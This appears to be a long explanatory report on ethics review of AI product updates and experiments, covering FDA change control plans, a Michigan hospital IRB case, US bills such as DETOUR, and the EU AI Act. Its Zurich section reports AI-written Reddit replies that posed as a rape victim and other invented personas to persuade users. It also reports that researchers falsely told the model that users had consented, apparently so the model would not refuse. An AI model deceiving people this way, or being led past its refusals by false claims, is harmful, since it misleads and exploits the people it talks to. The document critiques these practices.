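The FDA generally deals with updates as changes to a product, not as research on patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission, provided the device remains safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

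- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and how the device should perform after them.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will handle data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

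The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but skipping the new submission requires the plan.

The 2024 text explicitly covers systems that update themselves automatically, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan doesn't give a manufacturer general permission for autonomous learning or new uses. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* distinguishes learning in near real time from periodic retraining under controlled release, and the latter is much easier to fit into a plan. The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. Those on the market are generally locked between controlled updates, so Sparrow and colleagues are mostly arguing about systems that hospitals don't have yet.

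*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained its locked model under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. Before releasing the new version, the developers also compared it with the old one in subgroups of patients to confirm that it was not inferior.

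A subgroup check like this could have protected patients at the small hospital in the cutoff example. The developer would have to show that the new version is not worse for them by more than an agreed margin, so too little data would count against the update instead of in its favor. But the check works only for groups listed in advance.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among plans with a notification method, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, which patients will rarely see.

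In some ways, a change control plan resembles the protocol an ethics board could require for Cursor's updates, because the FDA approves a procedure instead of each version. But the plan's three parts cover whether the device stays safe and effective, not whether patients agreed to help train it or took extra tests for the developer's benefit.

Monitoring after release is another weak point. Hatherley and Sparrow criticized the FDA's original 2019 proposal for giving little detail on how this would work in practice, and for suggesting that manufacturers could monitor their own systems. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that isn't a reportable event. For example, a hospital would report a device that gave a patient a dangerous dose, but might never report one that missed slightly more tumors each month.

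The FDA (2026) is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In August it asked for comments on an approach that RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls "competency-based", which sounds more like assessing Weiss's trainee than a conventional machine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the approach's basic structure, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. This structure is close to Faden and Kass's idea of matching oversight to risk. The FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

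Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reported. He thinks these systems should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Hospital-built systems are also the most likely to be treated as quality improvement rather than research.

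### Does the argument apply to a chatbot?

Part of the argument applies easily to chatbots. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up gets no benefit from the rating in that conversation, and would do just as well with a model that ignored it. The exception for an implant that learns only from its wearer also applies to a chatbot that remembers a user's allergies only to give that user better recipes. It no longer applies if the company also uses those memories to train a model for everyone.

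The claim that live learning continues a research project is harder to apply to consumer chatbots. Hospitals and universities traditionally treat work with patients' data as research, but chatbot developers have no such tradition and would deny that the original training was human subjects research. The claim about generalizable knowledge is about as doubtful here as it was in medicine, though a model that learns which answers please people has learned something about people.

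The biggest difference between medical AI and chatbots is that chatbot users have no equivalent of a doctor who is supposed to put them first. This weakens the argument that the learning is research. Sparrow and colleagues reason that an activity that isn't solely for the patient's good can't be ordinary practice, so it must be research. But outside medicine, most of what companies do isn't solely for the customer's good. A supermarket that rearranges its shelves to sell more cereal isn't necessarily doing research, and it has no duty of loyalty to betray.

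But the absence of a doctor strengthens the case for some kind of independent review. In a hospital, a doctor can overrule a bad prediction and has a professional duty to do so. A chatbot user often has nobody to do this, and the FDA generally won't review the product unless the company intends it for medical use. Many people also confide in chatbots much as they would in a doctor. The company wants more users and better data, the same interest that worries Sparrow and colleagues in medicine.

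Faden and Kass's approach suits chatbots better than the research label does. A change to how a model responds to suicidal users would get independent review because of its possible effects on them, whether or not the company wanted to learn anything general, while a change to how it formats tables would not. The idea that users have a responsibility to contribute doesn't carry over. Patients in a learning health system owe something to an institution that is committed to their care and uses what it learns to improve that care. A company that makes no such commitment can ask people for their data, but it can't reasonably tell them they have a duty to provide it.

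## How ethics boards perform, from a Michigan hospital project to a Reddit experiment

Having an independent board review a chatbot's riskier changes would help only if the board could recognize and stop dangerous tests while letting harmless ones proceed. Research oversight has been both too strict and too weak. In Michigan, a federal finding interrupted a hospital project that was preventing deadly infections. At the University of Zurich, an ethics committee noticed serious problems with a plan to test AI persuasion on Reddit users, but the researchers went ahead without fixing them.

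### The Michigan checklist

Intensive care units (ICUs) often give patients drugs and fluids through a catheter in a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the catheter and cause infections that can kill. In the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University worked with the Michigan Health & Hospital Association to try to reduce these infections across the state, with funding from an agency of HHS.

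The best-known part of the project was a checklist of five practices. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Good evidence already supported these practices, but nobody knew whether a statewide program, which also included staff surveys and a system for reporting safety problems, would get ICUs to follow them consistently.

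*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 ICUs. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A unit with the mean rate and the average of about 190 catheter-days a month would have gone from about 18 infections a year to 3.

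The Michigan project compared ICUs with their own past and had no control group, so other changes in care could have caused part of the fall in infections. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, later controlled studies suggest that the effect was probably real. In a randomized trial outside Michigan, infections at hospitals that used the program fell by more than the general downward trend.

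### How the project became unapproved research

Johns Hopkins submitted the project to an IRB, which classified it as exempt. After a written complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (2007), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, disagreed. In a November 6 letter, it told Johns Hopkins that the safety program, data collection and staff surveys were non-exempt human subjects research, and that the subjects were both the patients and the people caring for them. The project had therefore needed proper board review, and informed consent unless a board waived it.

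This is a defensible reading of the rules. The government paid for the project, which tested whether a program worked and published the results for other hospitals to use. Johns Hopkins's policy was that evaluating an established program to improve it was not human subjects research. The office correctly replied that this "is not always true", but the reply gave hospitals little help in telling quality improvement from research.

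The hospital association told the participating hospitals to suspend the project until they had IRB approval, and Johns Hopkins told Pronovost to do the same. O'Reilly (2008) reported that physicians feared a precedent that could stifle many other safety projects. The surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the New York Times, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*.

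The Office for Human Research Protections (2008) answered in January that it had never banned the checklist, and that any hospital could use one purely to improve care without thinking about the research rules. That was true, but the previous November the office had acknowledged, as a corrective action, that hospitals would suspend "all activities related to the Initiative". A hospital administrator could reasonably have thought this included the checklist.

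By the office's explanation, a hospital could introduce the checklist for every patient without asking a research board, as long as it wasn't studying whether the checklist worked in order to inform others. Meyer criticized much the same double standard in reactions to A/B tests.

The Office for Human Research Protections closed the case on February 14, 2008. It agreed that the hospitals were now using the checklist only as ordinary care and that Johns Hopkins was receiving only de-identified data, so the university was no longer doing human subjects research. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent and for expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members decide without a full board meeting. Borror (2008), the office's director of compliance oversight, told the hospital association the same.

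The office never withdrew its finding about the original study, though people often describe its later decision as a reversal. The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* explained that the office had decided it was too late to regulate this project, and could step in again if someone complained about a similar one. The original study, which had lacked the required approval, was the main reason the checklist now counted as proven care.

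The case closed 100 days after the November letter. At the project's average pace, 103 ICUs would have had about 64,000 catheter-days in that time. If the pause made staff less careful and the infection rate rose by one per 1,000 catheter-days, about 64 more patients would have been infected. It isn't clear whether the rate rose, but the possible harm from stopping was much larger than any harm the study itself was likely to do.

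A board could still have helped by insisting that hospitals keep staff surveys and error reports confidential, since these can reveal which nurses break rules or criticize their superiors. A quick review at the start could have required this without delaying anything important. The damage came from the initial misclassification and then from a remedy that stopped useful work.

Pronovost also told Relias Media that requiring approval at each site raised a social justice problem, since 40% of Michigan's hospitals are rural (*Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*). A small hospital is less likely to have its own board, so it may drop out of a project that would have helped its patients.

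### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team of researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

The team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes its method. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. AI models then wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted the winning reply, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

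| Condition | What the model used | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalization | The post and guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community aligned | The post, with training on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comparison | Direct replies from ordinary users | 3% |

The AI replies did three to six times as well as human ones, but this doesn't show that AI argues that much better than people. The human figure includes hurried replies, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The team also replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, excluding those that later disappeared from the forum. This would have inflated the results if people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts.

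Another problem is that many of the replies contained lies about who was writing. According to the forum's moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity. A human willing to invent a life story might also have earned more deltas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of false testimony.

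To personalize replies, a model read up to 100 of a user's past posts and comments and guessed the user's personal details. In instructions reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They probably did this so that the model wouldn't refuse.

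Profiling users made the replies barely more persuasive. If the 478 posts were split evenly among the three conditions, the personalized replies received about two more deltas than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A board that had asked whether the study needed to profile people could have removed the most intrusive part of the study with little loss to the science.

### Good advice that nobody had to follow

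In April 2024, the ethics committee of the university's arts and social sciences faculty considered four proposed studies, of which only the Reddit study used AI bots. It called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Following this advice would have prevented the experiment as it was run, because the forum banned AI-written comments and Reddit banned misleading impersonation.

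But the university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". The team's summary said the university's ethics committee had approved the study, which would have made readers think the committee could have blocked it. In the US, a board's refusal does bind researchers whose work falls under the Common Rule.

The university later denied responsibility for the experiment. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. This seems inconsistent with the faculty's decision to give the principal investigator a formal warning. A simple safeguard would be for a committee's approval to lapse when a researcher leaves the institution.

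The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, asked the university to block publication, and told users on April 26. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university replied that it had no power to block publication. It also called the study's insights important and its risks, such as trauma, "minimal".

That judgment is hard to defend. Nobody checked how the experiment affected the people it deceived, and a rape survivor who had confided in a fellow "survivor" might feel badly betrayed to learn it was a machine. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, pointed to a harm to the forum itself, since people may stop debating there if they can't trust that they're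 talking to humans. An ordinary assessment of risk to each participant would probably miss that harm.

After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish and issued a full apology. Reddit banned the accounts. The ethics committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. Retraction Watch later confirmed that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but hadn't yet opened a formal investigation.

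### Could they have done it with consent?

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They had a point about earlier experiments, in which paid participants knew they were being observed. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, so an unwelcome one imposes little on them.

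People can consent to a study without being told everything about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which participants gave informed consent to conversations but weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee approved the work. OpenAI, which did not need to consult a research board, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, so the forum's users did not unknowingly debate a bot.

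*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came even closer to what the Zurich team wanted. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot, which quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

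This result also helps us interpret the Zurich experiment, where the replies hid who wrote them but not that they were meant to persuade. People had asked for opposing arguments, so the setting was closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of covert steering. We can therefore learn little from the Zurich figures about how well a chatbot could influence people who came to it for something else.

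The review boards at Yale and Columbia both deemed the study by Velez and colleagues exempt. If they relied on the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which must be brief, they interpreted "brief" broadly enough to include eight weeks. Another board might well have required full review.

### What research on boards has found

Two unusual cases can't show how boards normally perform. The Government Accountability Office (2023), in *Institutional Review Boards*, counted about 2,300 US boards and found that federal agencies inspect few of them. The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021. If inspectors spread these visits evenly, each board would get one about every 17 years.

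Inspections mostly check whether a board follows its procedures, which doesn't show whether the board makes participants safer. Decades after the government made boards compulsory, the Government Accountability Office recommended that HHS bring experts together to work out how to measure whether boards protect participants.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies of US boards. It found that boards differed in how they applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided. None of the studies measured how well the boards protected people.

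The clearest evidence that boards disagree comes from researchers who send one protocol to many of them. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) did this for an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board declared the study exempt, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals, or almost 110 hours per clinic, not counting the boards' own time.

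Local conditions can justify some differences between boards, but hardly the difference between "exempt" and "too risky". Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded studies that involve several US institutions. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't make boards agree. The outcome now depends on which board reviews the study, and an AI company that chose its own board would have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

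Researchers would have difficulty finding out whether boards prevent serious harm, because serious harm in research is rare. If it affected one in 10,000 participants without review and half as many with it, an experiment would need about 470,000 participants under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Researchers could more easily study intermediate results, such as whether participants understand the consent form or whether a board's changes lower a study's risks.

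### The case against boards, and the defense

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that regulators designed the system for medical experiments and then extended it to interviews, surveys and observation without good evidence that these were harming people. He added that regulators seldom consulted social scientists. The government partly accepted this criticism in 2017, when it revised the Common Rule to exclude oral history and journalism from the definition of research.

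Schrag's argument matters for AI because most product tests look more like social science than medicine. A board used to drug trials might demand a long consent form for a change in a chatbot's greeting. But an AI that gives personal advice to distressed people can do more damage than an interviewer, so the argument is stronger for exempting low-risk tests than for exempting the whole industry.

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, went further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the system does more harm than good and can't be repaired by better training or more staff. Boards work from vague principles, rarely explain their decisions publicly, and don't have to follow their own precedents. Researchers usually can't appeal. A board gets blamed if it approves a study that hurts someone, but not if it blocks one that would have saved lives, so it has a strong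 incentive to be too cautious.

In a 2011 paper with Schneider, Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, proposed a method for estimating how many lives are lost when review delays research. In the simplest case, if a treatment will save 1,000 lives a year and review delays it by three months, the delay leads to 250 deaths. This assumes that doctors would otherwise have adopted the treatment three months sooner, and that review improved nothing. Most studies don't lead to a lifesaving treatment, but delaying the few that do could cause a very large number of deaths.

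Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) argues more broadly that a system created to prevent abuse now blocks useful medical research. He doesn't want to return to a time when researchers answered to nobody.

Defenders of boards can point to the 22 unethical studies, many by respected researchers, that the Harvard anesthesiologist Henry Beecher described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. Beecher's examples, like Tuskegee, are good evidence that researchers' consciences aren't enough to protect subjects.

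They are weaker evidence that boards made the difference, because public attitudes, malpractice law and medical training have also changed since the 1960s. Review also did not stop the Tuskegee study. A government panel considered it in 1969 and let it continue, and it ended only after a journalist exposed it in 1972. A defender of boards could answer that the panel was mostly doctors, and that this is why the rules now require members from outside science and outside the institution.

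Another defense is that boards do the most good by deterring unethical proposals, which leaves no record. A psychologist who knows a board will read the plan may never propose to insult teenagers, so counting rejections would make an effective system look useless. This is plausible, and the Zurich case offers some indirect support, since those researchers knew their committee could only advise them.

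Critics can use the same reasoning. Researchers who expect months of paperwork may never propose a harmless and valuable study, and nobody records those studies either, so neither side can settle the argument by appealing to studies that were never proposed. In *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019), Fernandez Lynch, Nicholls, Meyer and Taylor rejected the assumption that boards, like parachutes, so obviously work that nobody needs to test them.

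The case for sending AI companies to review boards currently rests on judgment about particular risks, with almost no measured evidence that review helps. That is a good reason to start with the tests most likely to hurt people, and to compare outcomes with and without review before extending it to everything else.

### Fitting review to AI

SACHRP, the HHS advisory committee, took up AI in 2022. Its recommendations mostly applied the existing definitions to AI studies instead of creating a separate system. The committee was concerned about bias and about AI's ability to identify people from supposedly anonymous records, which would make some exemptions for existing data less protective than they look.

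Other efforts add questions to the ordinary review form. The Department of Veterans Affairs piloted this approach, asking researchers about matters such as their system's transparency. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, object that such questions don't tell a board what counts as a good answer. They also note that the pilot measured how easy reviewers found the process, not whether it protected people better.

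Eto and colleagues propose to match review to how close a system is to affecting people. Before development begins, researchers must state what the system is for, whom it will serve, where it will operate, and what nobody may use its output to decide. The project then moves through three stages:

1. **Discovery.** The system learns from existing data and influences no decisions. The board looks mainly at consent, privacy, whether the data represent the right people, and whether the science is sound.
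2. **Validation.** People examine the system's output, but nobody acts on it. A student adviser might judge whether the system's risk scores look sensible without using them to advise real students. The board checks accuracy and bias across groups.
3. **Real-world use.** The output influences what happens to people, so the board gives the study its closest scrutiny.

In the third stage, people must be able to challenge or override the system without penalty. They should generally know when AI is involved, and researchers who deceive them must explain the deception afterward. There must also be a plan for shutting the system down. For adaptive systems, the board must approve a monitoring plan that specifies what researchers will measure, how often they will check it, who is responsible for responding, and what result will trigger a change or stop the study.

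The framework would have required the Zurich researchers to debrief the people they deceived, and might have led them to test their replies on informed volunteers first. For Cursor, it would require much the same protocol as a sensible board would want anyway. But it also requires assessing whether each significant change to a model's behavior or training data needs new approval. Composer's training data changed every five hours, so Cursor and the board would have to agree beforehand on what counts as significant.

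The triggers for stopping updates can also go off by mistake. Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer a year. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 18 false alarms a year on a single measure and about 180 on ten independent ones. A stricter trigger would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. One solution is to look closer after a single bad result, and to stop the updates automatically only if the problem persists or is severe.

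General-purpose chatbots fit the framework less easily. Eto and colleagues want a specific function and a target population that is "not 'everyone'", and ChatGPT has neither. A company could still specify both for one change at a time. For example, it could say that a warmer tone is for adults asking everyday questions and exclude conversations about medicine or self-harm from the test.

At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, and reviewers report feeling more confident when they use it. Eto and colleagues found this kind of evidence inadequate in the Veterans Affairs pilot, because reviewers can feel more confident without reviewing better. A fairer test would plant faults in AI protocols, give the same protocols to boards with and without the framework, and compare how many faults each group finds.

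The framework also assumes that research eventually ends. Once the institution approves a system for ordinary use, the board's authority stops and other managers take over. This is sensible for a system that stays fixed, but a product that keeps learning from its users would leave the board's supervision just as its changes began to affect the most people.

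## Two legal models, the DETOUR bill and the EU AI Act

A university ethics board generally has no power over a company's ordinary product tests, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have tried different ways to protect the people in those tests. The US DETOUR bill would make very large online companies set up their own review boards, but Congress has never passed it. The EU AI Act is already law. It requires companies to get people's consent before testing certain high-risk AI systems on them, though that protection mostly ends when the system goes on sale.

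### The argument for reviewing companies

In 2013, a year before Facebook's emotion experiment became public, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* that companies set up small committees to review experiments on their customers. Calo pointed out that a university researcher needs approval to experiment on people even if the aim is to help them, while a company can run a similar experiment without approval to make money at its customers' expense. The committee members would have different kinds of training and would apply ethical principles agreed in advance, without copying all the procedures of a university IRB. Their approval might give the company some protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

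Calo's argument is based on the company's conflict of interest, so it doesn't matter much whether the company wants generalizable knowledge. A board of this kind could review the warm-tone test even if the team only wanted to pick a tone. But a company that sets up a board voluntarily can also ignore it or close it. Facebook's internal review group, made up of employees, has the same weakness.

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues more broadly that regulators should widen the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. Software companies used to finish a product before selling it, but many now release it in a permanent "beta" and watch what people do with it. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case and compares it with projects that tested biometric payments in refugee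 camps or gave families free housing in return for living inside a marketing experiment. The harms Taylor describes also reach people who never use the product, such as the clients of a lawyer who files invented citations.

Taylor is right that the harm can spread well beyond the users, and under federal rules IRBs are supposed to leave most such harm out of their assessment. But if releasing a chatbot is itself an experiment on society, a board can't tell who the subjects are, when the experiment ends or who could refuse to take part. A law that requires review has to apply to something smaller, such as a particular test on a particular group of users.

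### How the DETOUR bill narrowed

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the FTC in 2014 to investigate Facebook's emotion experiment, according to the Augusta Free Press article *Warner, Fischer tout support for protecting consumers against dark patterns online*. He and Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, later introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR. The bill is mainly about dark patterns, but it would also stop large platforms from dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent.

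The 2019 bill defined such research as "the study, including through human experimentation, of overt or observable actions" and of mental states that researchers infer from behavior. A click is an observable action, so the definition covers nearly every A/B test. An independent board would have had to approve all such research, whatever its purpose. Under the Common Rule, a company can argue that a test was only meant to improve a product, but that argument wouldn't have worked under the bill.

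A drawback of the DETOUR bill is that a company comparing two shades of a button would have needed consent from everyone who saw either one. The bill directed an industry standards body to list harmless changes, including new layouts that came out of testing consumer preferences. But that list was about whether the finished design manipulates people, and it isn't clear that the list would have exempted the test itself from the consent requirement.

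The sponsors reintroduced the bill in December 2021, this time with partners in the House (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bipartisan Bicameral Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’*, 2021). The Senate bill kept the broad definition and added a requirement that companies delete data they had collected without proper consent.

The 2023 Senate bill was much narrower. It applied only to "covered research", which must involve interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". A test of whether people click more often would no longer count unless the company was also trying to change how they felt. The sponsors still described the bill more broadly, writing in *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office, that it would require consent for "behavioral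 experiments".

### What the 2023 bill would require

The bill covers companies under the FTC's jurisdiction that provide an online service with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period. A company of that size that did covered research would have to do the following:

- Get each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for the research. Accepting general terms of service wouldn't count.
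- Tell users at least every 90 days about the general purpose of any covered research that included their data.
- Tell the public, equally often, about covered research meant to increase engagement or sales.
- Let people who have consented opt out later, and then stop collecting or using their data for the research.
- Delete the user data if it finds that it lacked consent and can't get it within two business days. If it can't delete the data, it must stop the research.
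- Set up an independent review board that can approve, change or reject the research.

The DETOUR bill's consent rule is in some ways stricter than the one for universities. An IRB can waive consent for some low-risk studies, but the bill gives its boards no such power. The bill also doesn't accept consent from anyone under 17 or let a parent consent for them. A platform therefore couldn't run a controlled trial of whether a calmer chatbot helps anxious teenagers under 17, even with their parents' permission.

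The rule is also oddly weak, because it applies only when a company divides users into groups. Suppose Facebook wanted to know whether gloomier feeds make people post less. It would need consent to make half its users' feeds gloomier, but apparently not to make everyone's feed gloomier and compare this month with last month, even though the second test would affect twice as many people and give a less reliable result. This is close to Meyer's A/B illusion. The gap is only partial, because the board would still have to approve making everyone's feed gloomier.

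The deletion duty would do little about what a company had already learned. The bill's definition of user data excludes aggregated and de-identified data, so the company could keep its averages. The bill also has no rule for what should happen to a model trained on the deleted records. The same problem arises when someone withdraws chats from training.

The board's independence is also doubtful. The company would choose the board, and the sponsors' 2023 announcement called it an "internal Independent Review Board". Unlike the Common Rule, the bill doesn't require an outside member. The company would have to register the board with the FTC and report its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, and how the board fits into the company's management. The FTC would have two years to write rules protecting boards from the company's influence, and the board's independence would depend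 largely on those rules.

### Cursor, ChatGPT and the word "designed"

The table applies both definitions to tests from earlier cases. The last column shows whether the company would be large enough for the bill to apply.

| Test | 2019 definition | 2023 definition | More than 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 A/B test | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
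| MIT and OpenAI's trial of an engaging voice | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Cursor's A/B tests of Composer | Yes | Probably not | Not by itself |
| Koko's GPT-3 drafts | Yes | Probably | No |

Cursor's engineers look for signs that users are happy or sad, which they use as evidence of whether the code was any good, and they train the model to produce more of whatever gets a good response. On a very literal reading, that is an attempt to change people's emotions. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would mean that every company that wants satisfied customers is doing covered research.

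Cursor alone almost certainly has fewer than 100 million users, since there probably aren't that many programmers in the world. However, the bill's threshold applies to the company, not to each product. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owns the social network X, so Cursor's users might have come under the bill after the sale. That would depend partly on whether the FTC treated the parent company and its subsidiaries as one operator.

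OpenAI's A/B test is a harder case because the flattering version had emotional effects, possibly serious ones. But the 2023 definition depends on what the experimenter designed the intervention to do, and OpenAI was trying to make a more useful and likable chatbot. It would say, probably truthfully, that it never intended to alter anyone's emotions.

The bill avoids this problem in its rules on interfaces, which cover any design with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing people's choices. A company therefore can't excuse a manipulative consent screen by claiming good intentions. If the bill's research rules had used the same words, they might have covered the April test, at least once OpenAI had reason to expect the effect.

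The 2023 definition seems to cover OpenAI's trial with MIT, because the trial used an engaging voice meant to appeal to people's emotions. That trial already had consent and an IRB's approval, so the bill would have added a second board's review to the careful study without covering the riskier product test.

Koko's drafts were meant to comfort people, so they probably count as an attempt to alter emotions. But Koko is far too small for the bill to apply, and the FTC has only limited power over nonprofits. A size threshold makes more sense if the main worry is how many people a company can influence at once than if it is how badly a test could hurt each of them.

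### Why Congress hasn't passed it

The 2019 bill arguably covers too much and the 2023 bill too little. A compromise bill would cover tests reasonably likely to affect users' emotions, health or important decisions, and exempt the rest. It would need a quick way to decide which tests qualify, or companies would send thousands of trivial ones to the board.

Companies might also object on free speech grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), about a different bill, explains that a platform's decisions about what to display and in what order may be protected expression. Courts treat some limits on design features as restrictions on speech and others as ordinary regulation. Mandatory disclosures can raise the same issue, but courts are more lenient when a company only has to state plain facts about its own product. DETOUR's 90-day notices might be upheld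 on that basis. A board that could veto changes to a news feed would probably be harder to defend.

The *DETOUR Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the 2023 bill as defunct. The bill expired with the Congress in which it was introduced, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it.

A narrower proposal, the SPY Kids Act, has gone further. The House passed it on June 29, 2026, as part of the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, though the KIDS Act's chances in the Senate looked poor. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, explains that the SPY Kids Act would ban "market or product-focused research" on users under 17. The only exception Bernard describes is for research that a platform uses solely to improve its privacy, security, transparency or safety.

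The SPY Kids Act bans this research instead of requiring a board to review it. A ban is simpler, and a company couldn't evade it by appointing a friendly board. But many useful studies have mixed purposes. A platform that tested whether fewer notifications help teenagers sleep might break the law if it also used the results to keep them as customers. The ban also applies only if the platform actually knows that a user is a minor or deliberately avoids finding out, which the Congressional Research Service considers harder to prove than the "should have known" standard elsewhere in the bill. The ban covers the platforms regulated by the bill's main child-safety provisions, which are aimed at social media. A separate part of the bill covers chatbots and requires disclosures and crisis information.

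### Trials under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is mostly a product safety law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules and in which AI can serve as a safety component. Its Section A includes medical devices and toys, and its Section B includes cars and aircraft.

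Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people before it sells the system or puts it into use. The article originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to the products in Section A, so it can now cover an AI that reads lung scans. Other EU and national laws on testing such products still apply.

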